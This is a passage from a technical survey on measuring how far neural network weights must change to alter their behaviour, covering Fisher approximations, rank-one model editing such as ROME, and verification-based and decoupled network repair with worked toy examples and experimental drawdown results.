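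Early in training, a given change in the weights produced a large change in the outputs. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell, and it leveled off at about the time the error on test images stopped improving. For most of training, larger changes in the weights from one pass through the data to the next tended to go with smaller changes in the function. When measured from the starting point, however, weight distance and function distance rose together, although the relationship between them changed during training.

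They also trained the network on 5,000 of the images from three random starting points. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, while the functions began close together, followed almost the same path at first, and separated late in training. All three networks reached about 50 percent accuracy on test images. Part of the distance between their weights may be due only to a different order of hidden units.

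These networks were small by current standards, and training steps are not minimal modifications, so the ratios don't carry over to a repair. The experiment does show that no constant factor converts weight distance into function distance, even for one network on one training run.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred images were enough to estimate the function distance to within a few percent. Detecting rare disagreements between two networks takes far more images. If the networks agree on n randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95 percent confident only that they disagree on less than about 3/n of all inputs, which is 1 percent when n is 300.

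### The Fisher approximation

For very small modifications, the weights do determine the change in outputs through a simple formula. The KL divergence is zero when δ = 0 and can never be negative, so it has no slope there, and its leading term is quadratic:

average KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. For each input, a class is drawn at random according to the network's own probabilities. The gradient for a weight is how fast the logarithm of that class's probability changes with the weight. The entry for a pair of weights is the product of their two gradients, averaged over inputs and drawn classes. Many researchers use the gradients from training instead, but Dhawan and colleagues warn that the resulting matrix has a weaker theoretical justification and can behave differently.

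For the single input (3, 4) in the toy network, the entry for the weight from h₂ to class 1 is h₂²·p₁·p₂ = 4 × 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.071. Adding c to that weight should therefore give a KL divergence of about 0.035c². The approximation and the true value for several modifications are:

| Modification | True KL divergence on (3, 4) | ½ δᵀFδ |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the weight from h₂ to class 1 | 0.00038 | 0.00035 |
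| Add 2 to it, which produces a tie | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Add 2.5 to it, which makes class 1 win | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Add 1 to both incoming weights of h₁, which also produces a tie | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rescale h₂ tenfold | 0 | 9.3 |

The approximation is good for the smallest change but too low by a factor of about four at the tie. The network assigns its answer on this input a probability of 98 percent, and probabilities that close to 1 barely change when the scores change slightly. Near a tie, the probabilities change much more, but the approximation doesn't include this increase because F describes only the starting point.

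The estimate for h₁ is zero because of its ReLU. On (3, 4), the input sum to h₁ is −5, so it outputs 0, and a slight change in its incoming weights leaves the output at 0. But adding 1 to both weights raises the sum to 2, so the hidden values become (2, 2) and both scores are 0.

The last row shows an error in the opposite direction. The quadratic formula adds the separate effects of changing the incoming and outgoing weights but omits the product of the two changes. Without that product, the effects of a large rescaling don't cancel. For a very small rescaling, the separate effects cancel each other, and the formula correctly gives zero. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that any local analysis of the weights includes directions along these symmetries, in which the function does not change.

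So ½ δᵀFδ is a poor guide to the nearest network that classifies an input differently, unless the input's top two classes are already nearly tied. It is more useful for keeping other outputs roughly the same when the weights change slightly.

### A summary in place of the data

The Fisher matrix F lets us estimate a function distance without keeping the inputs. This is useful in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, penalises each weight's squared change in proportion to that weight's diagonal entry in F and ignores the other entries. Benjamin and colleagues instead stored 1,024 examples from earlier tasks and penalised changes in the network's outputs on them. In their test on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, this preserved performance on the first task better than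 elastic weight consolidation did, but not better than a related method called synaptic intelligence.

Their examples also took less memory. For a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, elastic weight consolidation has to store 1,148,820 extra numbers, about as many as there are pixels in 1,465 digit images. The full matrix would be too large to store for most networks. For the SqueezeNet classifier, which has 727,626 weights and biases, it would have about 529 billion entries.

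A common compromise keeps more than the diagonal of F by treating each layer separately. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes Martens and Grosse's version, which approximates a layer's part of F by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. One holds the average products of pairs of the layer's inputs, and the other the average products of pairs of gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices hold two million numbers instead of a trillion.

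*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses the same approximation to combine networks fine-tuned for different tasks. The method adds up the weight changes from the separate tasks, and each change can disturb the outputs on the other tasks. If τ is the change for a new task, the disturbance to an old task is τᵀGτ, up to a constant, where G plays a role similar to F but measures squared differences in outputs. Once G has been computed from the old task's data, anyone can train a new task with τᵀGτ as a penalty without seeing that data.

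Dhawan and colleagues argue that the problem is the quadratic formula itself. In several of their examples, it preserved earlier tasks poorly even with the full, unsimplified matrix. Their alternative keeps the weights of both networks and follows the difference between them from layer to layer. It treats the multiplications by weights exactly and simplifies only the ReLUs, assuming that each unit is on or off as it was in the original network. From the data it needs only the mean and covariance of the inputs and the fraction of inputs on which each hidden unit is on. It then models each ReLU as being on with that probability, independently of the others.

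On the toy network, this method correctly gives zero for the tenfold rescaling, because it includes the product of the two changes. If (3, 4) were the only input, it would still miss the modification that switches h₁ on, because it keeps the original on-off pattern. In continual learning, it was competitive with methods that store many examples, and it used much less memory.

### Weighting a layer's changes by its inputs

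When only one linear layer changes, we can measure the disturbance to its outputs exactly. Let W be the layer's weight matrix, k its input and Wk its output. (For the output layer of the toy network, k is the list of hidden values.) A modification Δ changes the output on k by Δk. Averaged over the data, the squared length of this change is

mean of ‖Δk‖² = mean of tr(Δkkᵀ Δᵀ) = tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and C is the mean of kkᵀ. C is called the second-moment matrix, and its entry for two coordinates is the average of their product. If C is the identity matrix, tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is the squared Frobenius norm of Δ. Otherwise it makes a weight change expensive in directions where the layer's inputs are usually large and cheap where they are usually small. The square root of tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is a data-weighted norm.

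Now suppose that the output on one particular input k has to change by r. We want the Δ that satisfies Δk = r with the smallest tr(ΔCΔᵀ). Each row d of Δ can be treated separately, with its own required change, the matching entry of r:

1. Minimise dᵀCd subject to dᵀk = r.
2. At the minimum, the gradient of dᵀCd, which is 2Cd, must be a multiple of k, the gradient of the constraint. So d is a multiple of C⁻¹k.
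3. The constraint fixes the multiple, which gives d = r·C⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

Putting the rows back together gives

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

with a disturbance of ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The matrix has rank one, because every row is a multiple of C⁻¹k. With the identity in place of C, the formula becomes rkᵀ/‖k‖₂², the smallest change in the Frobenius norm.

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, with k = (1, 1), r = 1 and C = diag(1, 0.01). The average square of the data is then 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second.

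| Edit | Δ | L2 length | Disturbance tr(ΔCΔᵀ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in L2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Smallest in the data-weighted norm | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The data-weighted edit is 40 percent longer than the L2 edit but disturbs the other outputs about 25 times less on average. This is because it puts nearly all the change on the second coordinate, which is large in k and usually close to zero in other inputs. On an unusual input such as (0, 1), however, it changes the output by 0.99, about twice as much as the L2 edit does.

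If the second coordinate were always zero in the data, C would have no inverse, and the edit (0, 1) would cause no measured disturbance. When C comes from a small sample, some directions can look unused just because no input in the sample uses them.

The data-weighted norm also removes one ambiguity in the weights, the scale of each hidden unit. If we multiply a hidden unit's value by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, C changes to compensate exactly, so tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is the same for the equivalent weight change. For a classifier's output layer, the data-weighted distance to a tie with one rival class is m/√(2hᵀC⁻¹h), where m is the margin. Unlike the L2 distance, m/(√2‖h‖₂), it doesn't change when the hidden units are rescaled.

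The difference can affect whether another input keeps its label. Suppose that the toy network's data are (3, 4), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with hidden values (0, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 3), and that we want a tie on (3, 4). The smallest L2 change has length 1.41 and moves both weights from h₂ by 1. It changes the scores for (1, 0) from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which flips its label. The data-weighted solution moves the weights from h₂ by the same amounts, but also lowers the weight from h₁ to class 1 by 2 and raises the one to class 2 by 2. Its length is 3.16, but it leaves the scores for (1, 0) unchanged. Both solutions also produce a tie on (2, 1), because its hidden values are a multiple of those of (3, 4).

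### Rewriting a single association

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, by Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), turned the rank-one formula into a practical method for editing networks that generate images. It treats one layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored value when it receives a key. The goal is to give one key k a new value v while keeping the error on all the old key-value pairs as small as possible. If the original weights W already minimise that error, a weight change Δ adds error proportional to tr(ΔCΔᵀ), and the solution is the formula above with r = v − Wk.

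Their layers also include nonlinear steps, so the formula does not give the exact edit, and they instead fix the direction C⁻¹k and search for the best multiple of it for each row. In one experiment they edited a generator of church pictures that sometimes added text resembling a stock-photo watermark. In 1,000 images from the original generator, this text appeared 64 times in the middle and 26 times at the bottom. After a rank-one change to one layer, it appeared in none. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies the method to image classifiers. Its experiments suggest that the edit must be restricted to rank one to avoid overfitting the few examples that define it.

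Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the formula to change facts in language models. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), could make GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, place the Space Needle in Paris:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle", and average the inputs to one middle layer at the last word fragment of the name. The average is the key k.
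2. Search for an output v of that layer that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its general description of the Space Needle close to the original.
3. Add the rank-one matrix for r = v − Wk to the layer's weights.

The weights change only in the last step. Meng and colleagues compute the matrix C once from Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the sample as 100,000 random pieces of that text. The choice of text matters because changes along directions that are rare in Wikipedia carry little penalty, even if those directions are common in, say, computer code.

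ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the method to many facts by collecting their keys as the columns of a matrix K and the required changes as the columns of R. The weight change that minimises the disturbance to old outputs plus the squared error on the new ones is Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹. C is a sum over old keys, not an average, and its size sets how much weight the old outputs receive. The new facts no longer have to hold exactly, and with the numbers from the two-coordinate example, the edit would achieve 101/102 of the required change.

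All these methods measure disturbance at the output of the edited layer, but later layers may amplify some changes and cancel others. The Kronecker approximation to the Fisher matrix roughly accounts for this with a second matrix, B, for the layer's outputs. The KL divergence at the network's output is then about ½ tr(BΔCΔᵀ). If r is already fixed, B doesn't change the best edit, because the same derivation leads to the same formula. B matters when several values of r are acceptable, because some disturb the final output less than others.

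*CrispEdit* (2026) limits an edit using a quadratic estimate of how much it changes the network's final predictions on a reference dataset. According to the paper, many earlier editing methods solve a more restrictive version of this problem. For example, a method that forbids any change in a layer's outputs on the reference data rules out edits whose effects later layers would cancel.

The same choice arises when rounding weights to save memory. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) describes a leading method, LDLQ, that rounds each layer to keep a quantity of the form tr(ΔCΔᵀ) small, where Δ is the rounding error. The paper's own method, YAQA, instead uses a better approximation to the KL divergence of the whole model. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses a Kronecker approximation for the same purpose and applies it to rounding errors in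 both the weights and the values passed between layers.

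## Changing the weights of one hidden layer

A change to the output layer affects the scores directly, but a change to a hidden layer first passes through at least one ReLU. The scores are then no longer weighted sums of the unknown changes, so a single linear program can't find the nearest modification. Hidden layers are still worth changing because they often have many more weights, and changing them can separate inputs that changing the output layer cannot.

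### Turning weight changes into inputs

Goldberger and colleagues start from the fact that when the input is fixed and only one layer changes, everything before that layer is constant. In the toy network, let w₁ and w₂ now be the changes to the weights from x₁ to h₁ and h₂, and w₃ and w₄ the changes to the weights from x₂. On the input (3, 4), the hidden values become:

- h₁ = ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)) = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)
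- h₂ = ReLU(3(2 + w₂) + 4(−1 + w₄)) = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

These formulas describe another small network, whose inputs are the four weight changes. Its weights are the old input values, 3 and 4, and its biases are the old sums, −5 and 2. The output layer is unchanged.

The same construction works for any layer of a larger network:

1. Run the original network on the fixed input, and record the list of values v that enters the layer to be changed.
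2. Build a network whose inputs are the entries of ΔW, the unknown change to that layer's weight matrix W. Its first layer computes ReLU(ΔW v + Wv), so v supplies the weights and Wv the biases.
3. Attach the original later layers without altering them.
4. Ask a verifier whether any input with all its entries between −ε and ε gives the required classification.
5. Repeat with other values of ε, as in the binary search described earlier.

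If the verifier finds such an input, that input is a modification that works, and ε is an upper bound on the L∞ distance. If the verifier proves that none exists, ε is a lower bound. Existing verifiers can be used because the query consists of an ordinary network and a box of inputs.

The new network can have many inputs. In the watermark experiments, the hidden layer connected 784 pixels to 150 units, so changing it would mean searching over 117,600 weight changes. The number of ReLUs would stay at 150, and that number usually matters more for verification than the number of inputs. Goldberger and colleagues changed only the output layer in their reported experiments.

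Each further input needs its own copy of the new network, because the network's constants depend on the input. Suppose (3, 4) should move to class 1 while (1, 0) stays in class 2. The copy for (1, 0) has hidden values ReLU(1 + w₁) and ReLU(2 + w₂). Both copies take the same w₁ to w₄ as inputs, and the verifier must find values that meet both requirements. For 100 watermarks, the combined network would have 15,000 ReLUs. In a deep network, changing a later layer makes the combined network smaller, because the ReLUs before that layer have constant outputs and drop out of every copy.

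### An upper limit on the difficulty

The construction shows that changing one layer is no harder than verifying a network, apart from the work of building the copies. It doesn't show that the problem is hard, because easy problems, such as adding 2 and 2, can also be written as verification questions. A proof of hardness has to go in the other direction, turning every instance of some problem known to be hard into a modification problem.

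With one input and changes only to the last hidden layer, simple arithmetic gives the largest possible gain for a rival class, with no search through on-off patterns. If every weight can change by at most t, each hidden sum can move up or down by t times ‖v‖₁, independently of the other sums. The rival gains most when every unit whose outgoing weights favour it is raised and every unit whose outgoing weights favour the current class is lowered. The construction nevertheless turns this easy problem into an ordinary verification query. The arithmetic method doesn't work with several inputs, because each weight change then affects the sums for all of them.

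Sotoudeh and Thakur later called the repair of a single layer NP-hard and cited Goldberger and colleagues for it, as did Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. The cited paper recalls that verification is NP-complete and reduces modification to verification, but that is the wrong direction for showing that modification is NP-hard. The claim may still be true when there are many inputs, but it needs a separate proof. For a related repair problem, Wurm proves upper bounds on the difficulty and only conjectures that they are tight.

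### A tie at 2/7 and a switch above 5/7

The toy network is small enough that we can find the distance by hand. For the input (3, 4), the scores are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁, so class 1 wins exactly when h₁ is larger than h₂. If each of the four incoming weights can change by up to t, the sum for h₁ can rise to 7t − 5 and the sum for h₂ can fall to 2 − 7t.

At t = 2/7, h₂ reaches 0. The sum for h₁ is still at most −3, so h₁ is 0 too. With no hidden unit on, both scores are 0 and the classes tie. Class 1 can do no better than a tie between t = 2/7 and t = 5/7, because h₂ can't fall below 0 and h₁ stays at 0 until its sum becomes positive, which takes t > 5/7.

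The same gap between the distance to a tie and the distance to a win appears in the other norms. But in the output layer, class 1 wins as soon as the change exceeds the distance to a tie.

| Norm | Hidden layer, tie | Hidden layer, class 1 wins | Output layer, tie or win |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | above 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.5 | above 1.75 | 2 |
| L2 | 0.4 | above 1.08 | 1.41 |

This is why the problem statement should include a required gap μ between the scores. Goldberger and colleagues accept ties, so a binary search on this example would return 2/7. With a gap, the answer is (5 + μ/2)/7, which stays above 5/7 however small μ is, and is about 0.72 for the gap of 0.1 that Refaeli and Katz use. For the output layer, a tiny gap changes the distance only slightly, so leaving it out does little harm.

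For a watermark owner, the way the software resolves ties could change the measured resilience by a factor of 2.5. The label survives every change up to 5/7 if ties go to class 2, but it can disappear at 2/7 if they go the other way. Ruling out ties doesn't solve this, because then there is no smallest modification, as in the one-weight example, and linear-programming solvers don't accept strict inequalities. The choice of μ is somewhat arbitrary, and a gap of 0.1 means much less in a network with scores in the hundreds than it does here.

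The toy network also shows the extra freedom in a hidden layer. With a gap of 1, as in the earlier example with two inputs, moving (3, 4) to class 1 takes an L∞ change of 11/14, or about 0.79, in the hidden layer. Raising w₁ and w₃ and lowering w₂ and w₄ by this amount would also move (1, 0) to class 1. But w₂ can be set to 0.35 instead, which keeps both (1, 0) and (2, 1) in class 2 with the required gap and doesn't increase the distance. No change to the output weights alone could separate (2, 1) from (3, 4).

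### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur trace the difficulty of hidden-layer repair to the fact that each weight has two effects. Their example network has one input x and one output y. For positive inputs, only two of its hidden units matter:

- h₂ = ReLU(x)
- h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = −h₂ + h₃

If the weight from x to h₃ rises from 1 to 2, the unit's output grows twice as fast, which changes y linearly. The unit also turns on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, and this shift makes the output switch from one formula to another as the weight changes.

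Their solution is a "decoupled" network, which contains two copies of the original. One copy, the activation channel, only decides which ReLUs are on. The other, the value channel, produces the output. The network processes an input as follows:

1. The activation channel runs as an ordinary network, and each of its ReLUs is either on or off.
2. The value channel runs on the same input. Where the matching unit in the activation channel is on, a value unit passes its sum through unchanged, even if the sum is negative. Where the matching unit is off, the value unit outputs 0.
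3. The output of the value channel is the output of the whole network.

Before the repair, both channels have the same weights, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel unchanged. For a fixed input, the switches and the weights of the later layers are then constant, so the output is a linear function of the changed weights. Changing two layers of the value channel at once would bring back products of unknown weights.

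The method works with smooth activation functions such as tanh as well as ReLU. For a smooth function, the value unit uses the tangent line at the sum that the activation channel received. A first-order approximation is usually accurate only for small weight changes, but it is exact for a decoupled network by construction. Hsu and colleagues use a similar approximation for an ordinary network, so they have to check the real network afterwards.

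In the example, the output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. The new outputs are:

- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Bringing the first output down to −0.8 requires Δ₂ = 0.6. This also lowers the second output to −1.9, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ have to raise it by 1.7. Each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 and each unit of Δ₄ adds only 1, so the smallest choice in the L1 norm is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 with Δ₄ = 0. The smallest repair therefore has an L1 norm of about 1.73.

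The general procedure computes how fast each output changes with each weight in the chosen layer, writes every requirement as a linear inequality, and passes these inequalities to a linear-programming solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The procedure returns either the smallest repair of that layer, measured in the L1 or L∞ norm, or a proof that changing that layer of the value channel can't meet the requirements. This would be consistent with a hardness result for ordinary networks, because the linear program solves a different problem.

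### From single inputs to whole regions

A safety rule usually covers a region of infinitely many inputs. As with the lines of foggy digits, it is enough to repair the corners of the pieces on which the network is linear. In a decoupled network this also works for a hidden layer, because the boundaries between the pieces depend only on the activation channel, which the repair doesn't change.

Suppose the output of the example network should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so the linear program needs constraints only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. It includes x = 1 twice, once for each piece, because the pieces may no longer meet there after the repair. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is a single change, Δ₂ = −0.2. The outputs at the three points become −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

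The reduction to corners requires an activation function made of straight pieces, and those pieces have to be found first. Sotoudeh and Thakur could do this quickly for lines through large networks and for two-dimensional slices through medium-sized ones, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case. Their collision-avoidance rule covers a five-dimensional region. They could not find the pieces for the whole region, so they repaired only slices of it. Ten slices gave more than 150,000 corner points.

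### Accuracy lost in the experiments

A repaired network may misclassify inputs that it used to classify correctly. The accuracy it loses on a separate set of such inputs is called drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured drawdown in three tasks and compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on the inputs to be repaired and changes all the weights.

The largest network was SqueezeNet, restricted to nine classes. It classified 93.6 percent of standard test photographs correctly, but only 18.6 percent of 752 photographs chosen because image classifiers often get them wrong. With all 752 as the repair set, the method found a repair in seven of the ten layers it tried, proved that two had no repair, and ran out of time on the remaining one. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on the standard photographs by 5.3 percentage points and took about eight and a half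 minutes. Fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings, and took between one and three hours.

For the hundred lines of foggy digits, repairing the last hidden layer took almost 11 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for the output layer, but drawdown was 2.4 points rather than 5.9. Accuracy on other foggy images rose from 19.5 percent to 62.4 percent with the hidden-layer repair and to 65.5 percent with the output-layer repair.

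| Task | Layer changed | Drawdown, decoupled repair | Drawdown, fine-tuning (two settings where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 752 difficult photographs | best of ten | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | last hidden layer | 2.4 | 31.4 and 3.2 |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | output layer | 5.9 | 31.4 and 3.2 |
| Ten collision-avoidance slices | output layer | 0 | 11.9 |

In the collision-avoidance task, the repaired network kept all 5,466 correct answers in the drawdown set, while fine-tuning made 650 of them wrong. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations of the rule. The method proved that no hidden layer of the network had a suitable repair.

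Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the low drawdown to the guarantee that the change is as small as possible. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this guarantee, because fine-tuning also differed in changing every layer, and the SqueezeNet figure comes from whichever layer had the least drawdown. Fine-tuning sometimes did well. With its better settings, it took 1.6 seconds on the foggy digits, had a drawdown of 3.2 points and raised accuracy on other foggy images to 79.5 percent. However, it was trained only on sample points from the lines, so it couldn't guarantee anything about the points between them. With other settings and 50 lines, it failed, leaving the classifier no more accurate than chance.

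### A distance between different kinds of network

A decoupled repair of a hidden layer doesn't produce an ordinary network, and its weight changes usually don't work when copied into one. In the ordinary version of the example network, setting Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.13 makes h₃ switch on before x = 0.5, which raises the output there to −0.73, outside the required range. If only the same weights and bias can change, the smallest L1 change that works in the ordinary network is 1.9, with Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1.

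The repaired function can also have jumps. At x = 1, the activation channel switches h₃ on, and its value unit immediately outputs 1.13 instead of rising gradually from 0, so the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so no such network of any size can reproduce this function exactly.

The distance in a decoupled network can be smaller or larger than in an ordinary one. In the toy network, h₂ is on for the input (3, 4), so its value unit can pass a negative number through. Class 1 then wins as soon as the L∞ change exceeds 2/7, compared with 5/7 for the ordinary hidden layer. For the input (−1, 1), both hidden units are off and the scores are tied at 0. In the ordinary network, a change just above 1.5 switches h₁ on and makes class 1 win. In the decoupled network, both value units output 0 whatever their weights are, so changing those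 weights cannot make class 1 win.

A decoupled distance is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the nearest ordinary network. It can't be used to determine how much a thief has to alter a watermarked copy that keeps its architecture. Someone who only wants correct outputs may not mind using a decoupled network, since running the second channel adds little computation. Changes to the output layer are an exception because no ReLU comes after them, so the repaired network is equivalent to an ordinary one. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave converting other repaired networks back to ordinary ones to future work.

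### Keeping the original architecture

Tao and colleagues also use linear programs, but they repair an ordinary network. For each input in the repair set, they record which ReLUs are on and which are off in the original network. They then add constraints that keep the sum entering each "on" unit at zero or above and the sum entering each "off" unit below zero. Under these constraints, the outputs are linear in the weights of the one layer being changed. Any solution to the linear program is a correct repair, and the solver finds a solution in polynomial time if one exists.

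The linear program excludes every repair that switches a ReLU on or off. On the input (3, 4), h₁ has to stay off, so it can't raise the score of class 1, and h₂ can't fall below 0. Changing the hidden weights can therefore make the two classes tie, but can't make class 1 score higher. The solver would fail if the required gap between the scores were above zero, although a change of slightly more than 5/7 works. So a failure doesn't prove that no repair exists, and a repair that the solver finds may not be the nearest. Tao and colleagues also minimise a combination of the changes to the weights and outputs, so even within their constraints the result is not necessarily the smallest weight change.

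They also let the biases of the chosen layer and all later layers change, which recovers some freedom. The program stays linear because a later bias is added to a sum and doesn't multiply any of the unknown weights. This is enough to change the classification in the toy example. If the hidden and output biases can also change by up to t, h₂ can fall to 2 − 8t, and the output biases can add 2t to the difference in favour of class 1. Class 1 then wins for any t above 2/9, without switching any ReLU.

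Repairing a whole region takes another step, because checking its corners isn't enough when a ReLU switches inside it. In one example from Tao and colleagues, the output should lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the two endpoints leaves an output of 0.532 at x = 2, where a hidden unit switches on. They first change that unit's weight and bias so that it switches on at x = 3 instead. The network is then linear over the whole interval, and a second linear program repairs the endpoints. Because this method changes the two layers one after the other, it does not minimize the total change across both.

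The method handled image classifiers as large as ResNet152. Regions with many dimensions remain a problem because the linear program must include every corner of the region. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴.

Drawdown results were less favourable for both methods in an independent comparison. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, used them to repair between 50 and 1,000 adversarial examples in three digit classifiers. The decoupled method corrected all the examples in every test, but its drawdown ranged from 0.7 to 77 points. The architecture-preserving method failed in most of the tests on the smallest network.

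Neither method had consistently lower drawdown. On a convolutional network with the largest input perturbations, the decoupled repairs lost between 37 and 57 points and the architecture-preserving ones between 2 and 7. On the larger fully connected network with the smallest perturbations, the decoupled repairs lost less than 2 points and the architecture-preserving ones between 4 and 28. Chi and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so the tests may favor that method. It leaves the original weights alone and adds small networks to correct the outputs. Still, the results show that a small weight change in one layer can be very damaging.

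### Repairing a rule one counterexample at a time

A method that can repair only a finite list of inputs can still try to enforce a rule over a whole region. Goldberger and colleagues do this by alternating between two tasks:

1. Start a list with one known input on which the network breaks the rule.
2. Find the smallest change to the original network that corrects every input on the list.
3. Ask a verifier whether the changed network obeys the rule throughout the region.
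4. If it does, stop. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

Every round starts from the original network, so the changes don't accumulate. If the loop stops, the result is the smallest change to the chosen layer that makes the network satisfy the rule. This is because any network that satisfies the rule must also be correct on every input on the list, so it can't be closer to the original than the nearest network that is correct on the whole list.

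They tried this on the network from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Under certain conditions, the network should advise a weak turn or no turn, but a verifier had found an input on which it advised something else. The loop changed only the output layer and measured distance in L1. It changed one weight by about 0.002 in the first round, one by about 0.003 in the second, and two by no more than about 0.003 each in the third. The verifier was still checking the third network after several days, when the researchers stopped it without a proof.

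The unfinished run gives a lower bound. The second list required a change of about 0.003, so any network that obeys the rule and differs only in its output layer must be at least that far away. The run gives no upper bound, because none of the three networks has been shown to obey the rule. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because a region can contain endless new counterexamples. Goldberger and colleagues found that their counterexamples lay fairly far apart, which suggests that the network broke the rule in several places rather than in one small area.

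Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, divide the input region into parts instead of searching for the nearest network. They make a separately repaired copy of the network for each part where verification fails, and add a gate that sends each input to the right copy. They succeeded on 98.46 percent of their ACAS Xu repair tasks, in 6.5 minutes on average. Across all their experiments, the repaired networks scored 97.51 percent on a measure of how closely they follow the originals. But the result is a collection of networks, and they place no limit on how far each copy may move from the original.

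## Changing several layers at once

The repairs described so far change only one layer. A thief removing a watermark has no reason to stop at one, and memory faults can occur in any layer. A watermark owner therefore cares about the smallest change across all layers, which can be much smaller than the smallest change to a single layer.

### Products of weight changes

Goldberger and colleagues write out the scores of the toy network when all eight weights can change. Let w₁ to w₄ be the changes to the weights into the hidden units, as before. Let w₅ and w₆ be the changes to the weights from h₁ to classes 1 and 2, and w₇ and w₈ the changes to those from h₂. On the input (3, 4), the hidden values are still h₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2), but the scores become:

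- score of class 1 = (1 + w₅)·h₁ + (−1 + w₇)·h₂
- score of class 2 = (−1 + w₆)·h₁ + (1 + w₈)·h₂

When only one layer changes, fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off makes the scores linear in the unknowns. That no longer works here. If h₁ is off and h₂ is on, the score of class 1 is

(−1 + w₇)(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2) = −2 − 3w₂ − 4w₄ + 2w₇ + 3w₂w₇ + 4w₄w₇

The last two terms multiply a change in one layer by a change in the other.

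Suppose this score must rise from −2 to at least −0.5. Setting w₄ to −0.375 is enough, because h₂ falls to 0.5. Setting w₇ to 0.75 is also enough, because the weight rises to −0.25 while h₂ stays at 2. Halfway between these two modifications, w₄ = −0.1875 and w₇ = 0.375, and the score is −0.625 × 1.25, or about −0.78, which is too low. No linear program can express this requirement, because two modifications meet it but the one halfway between them does not, as with the choice among several new labels.

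Adding 0-or-1 variables doesn't remove the products of weights either. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) uses such variables to let a solver choose which ReLUs are on when one hidden layer changes. When several layers change, the products remain even after every ReLU is fixed as on or off, and each further layer adds another factor. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) cites these high-order products and the ReLUs as the reason its method changes only one layer.

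The trick of turning weight changes into the inputs of a second network also fails because of the products. The second network would have to multiply one input by another, which a network of fixed weights and ReLUs can't do exactly. Goldberger and colleagues left the problem to future work and suggested cutting the network into pieces and changing one layer in each.

### How much a second layer can save

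Changing several layers at once can make the distance much shorter because their weights multiply. For example, a chain of four weights, each equal to 1, multiplies an input of 1 in turn and outputs 1. Suppose the output should be 16.

| Weights changed | New value of each | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.24 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Small increases in successive layers compound, so a proof that covers changes of up to 14 in any one weight does not cover a change of 1 in each of the four weights at once.

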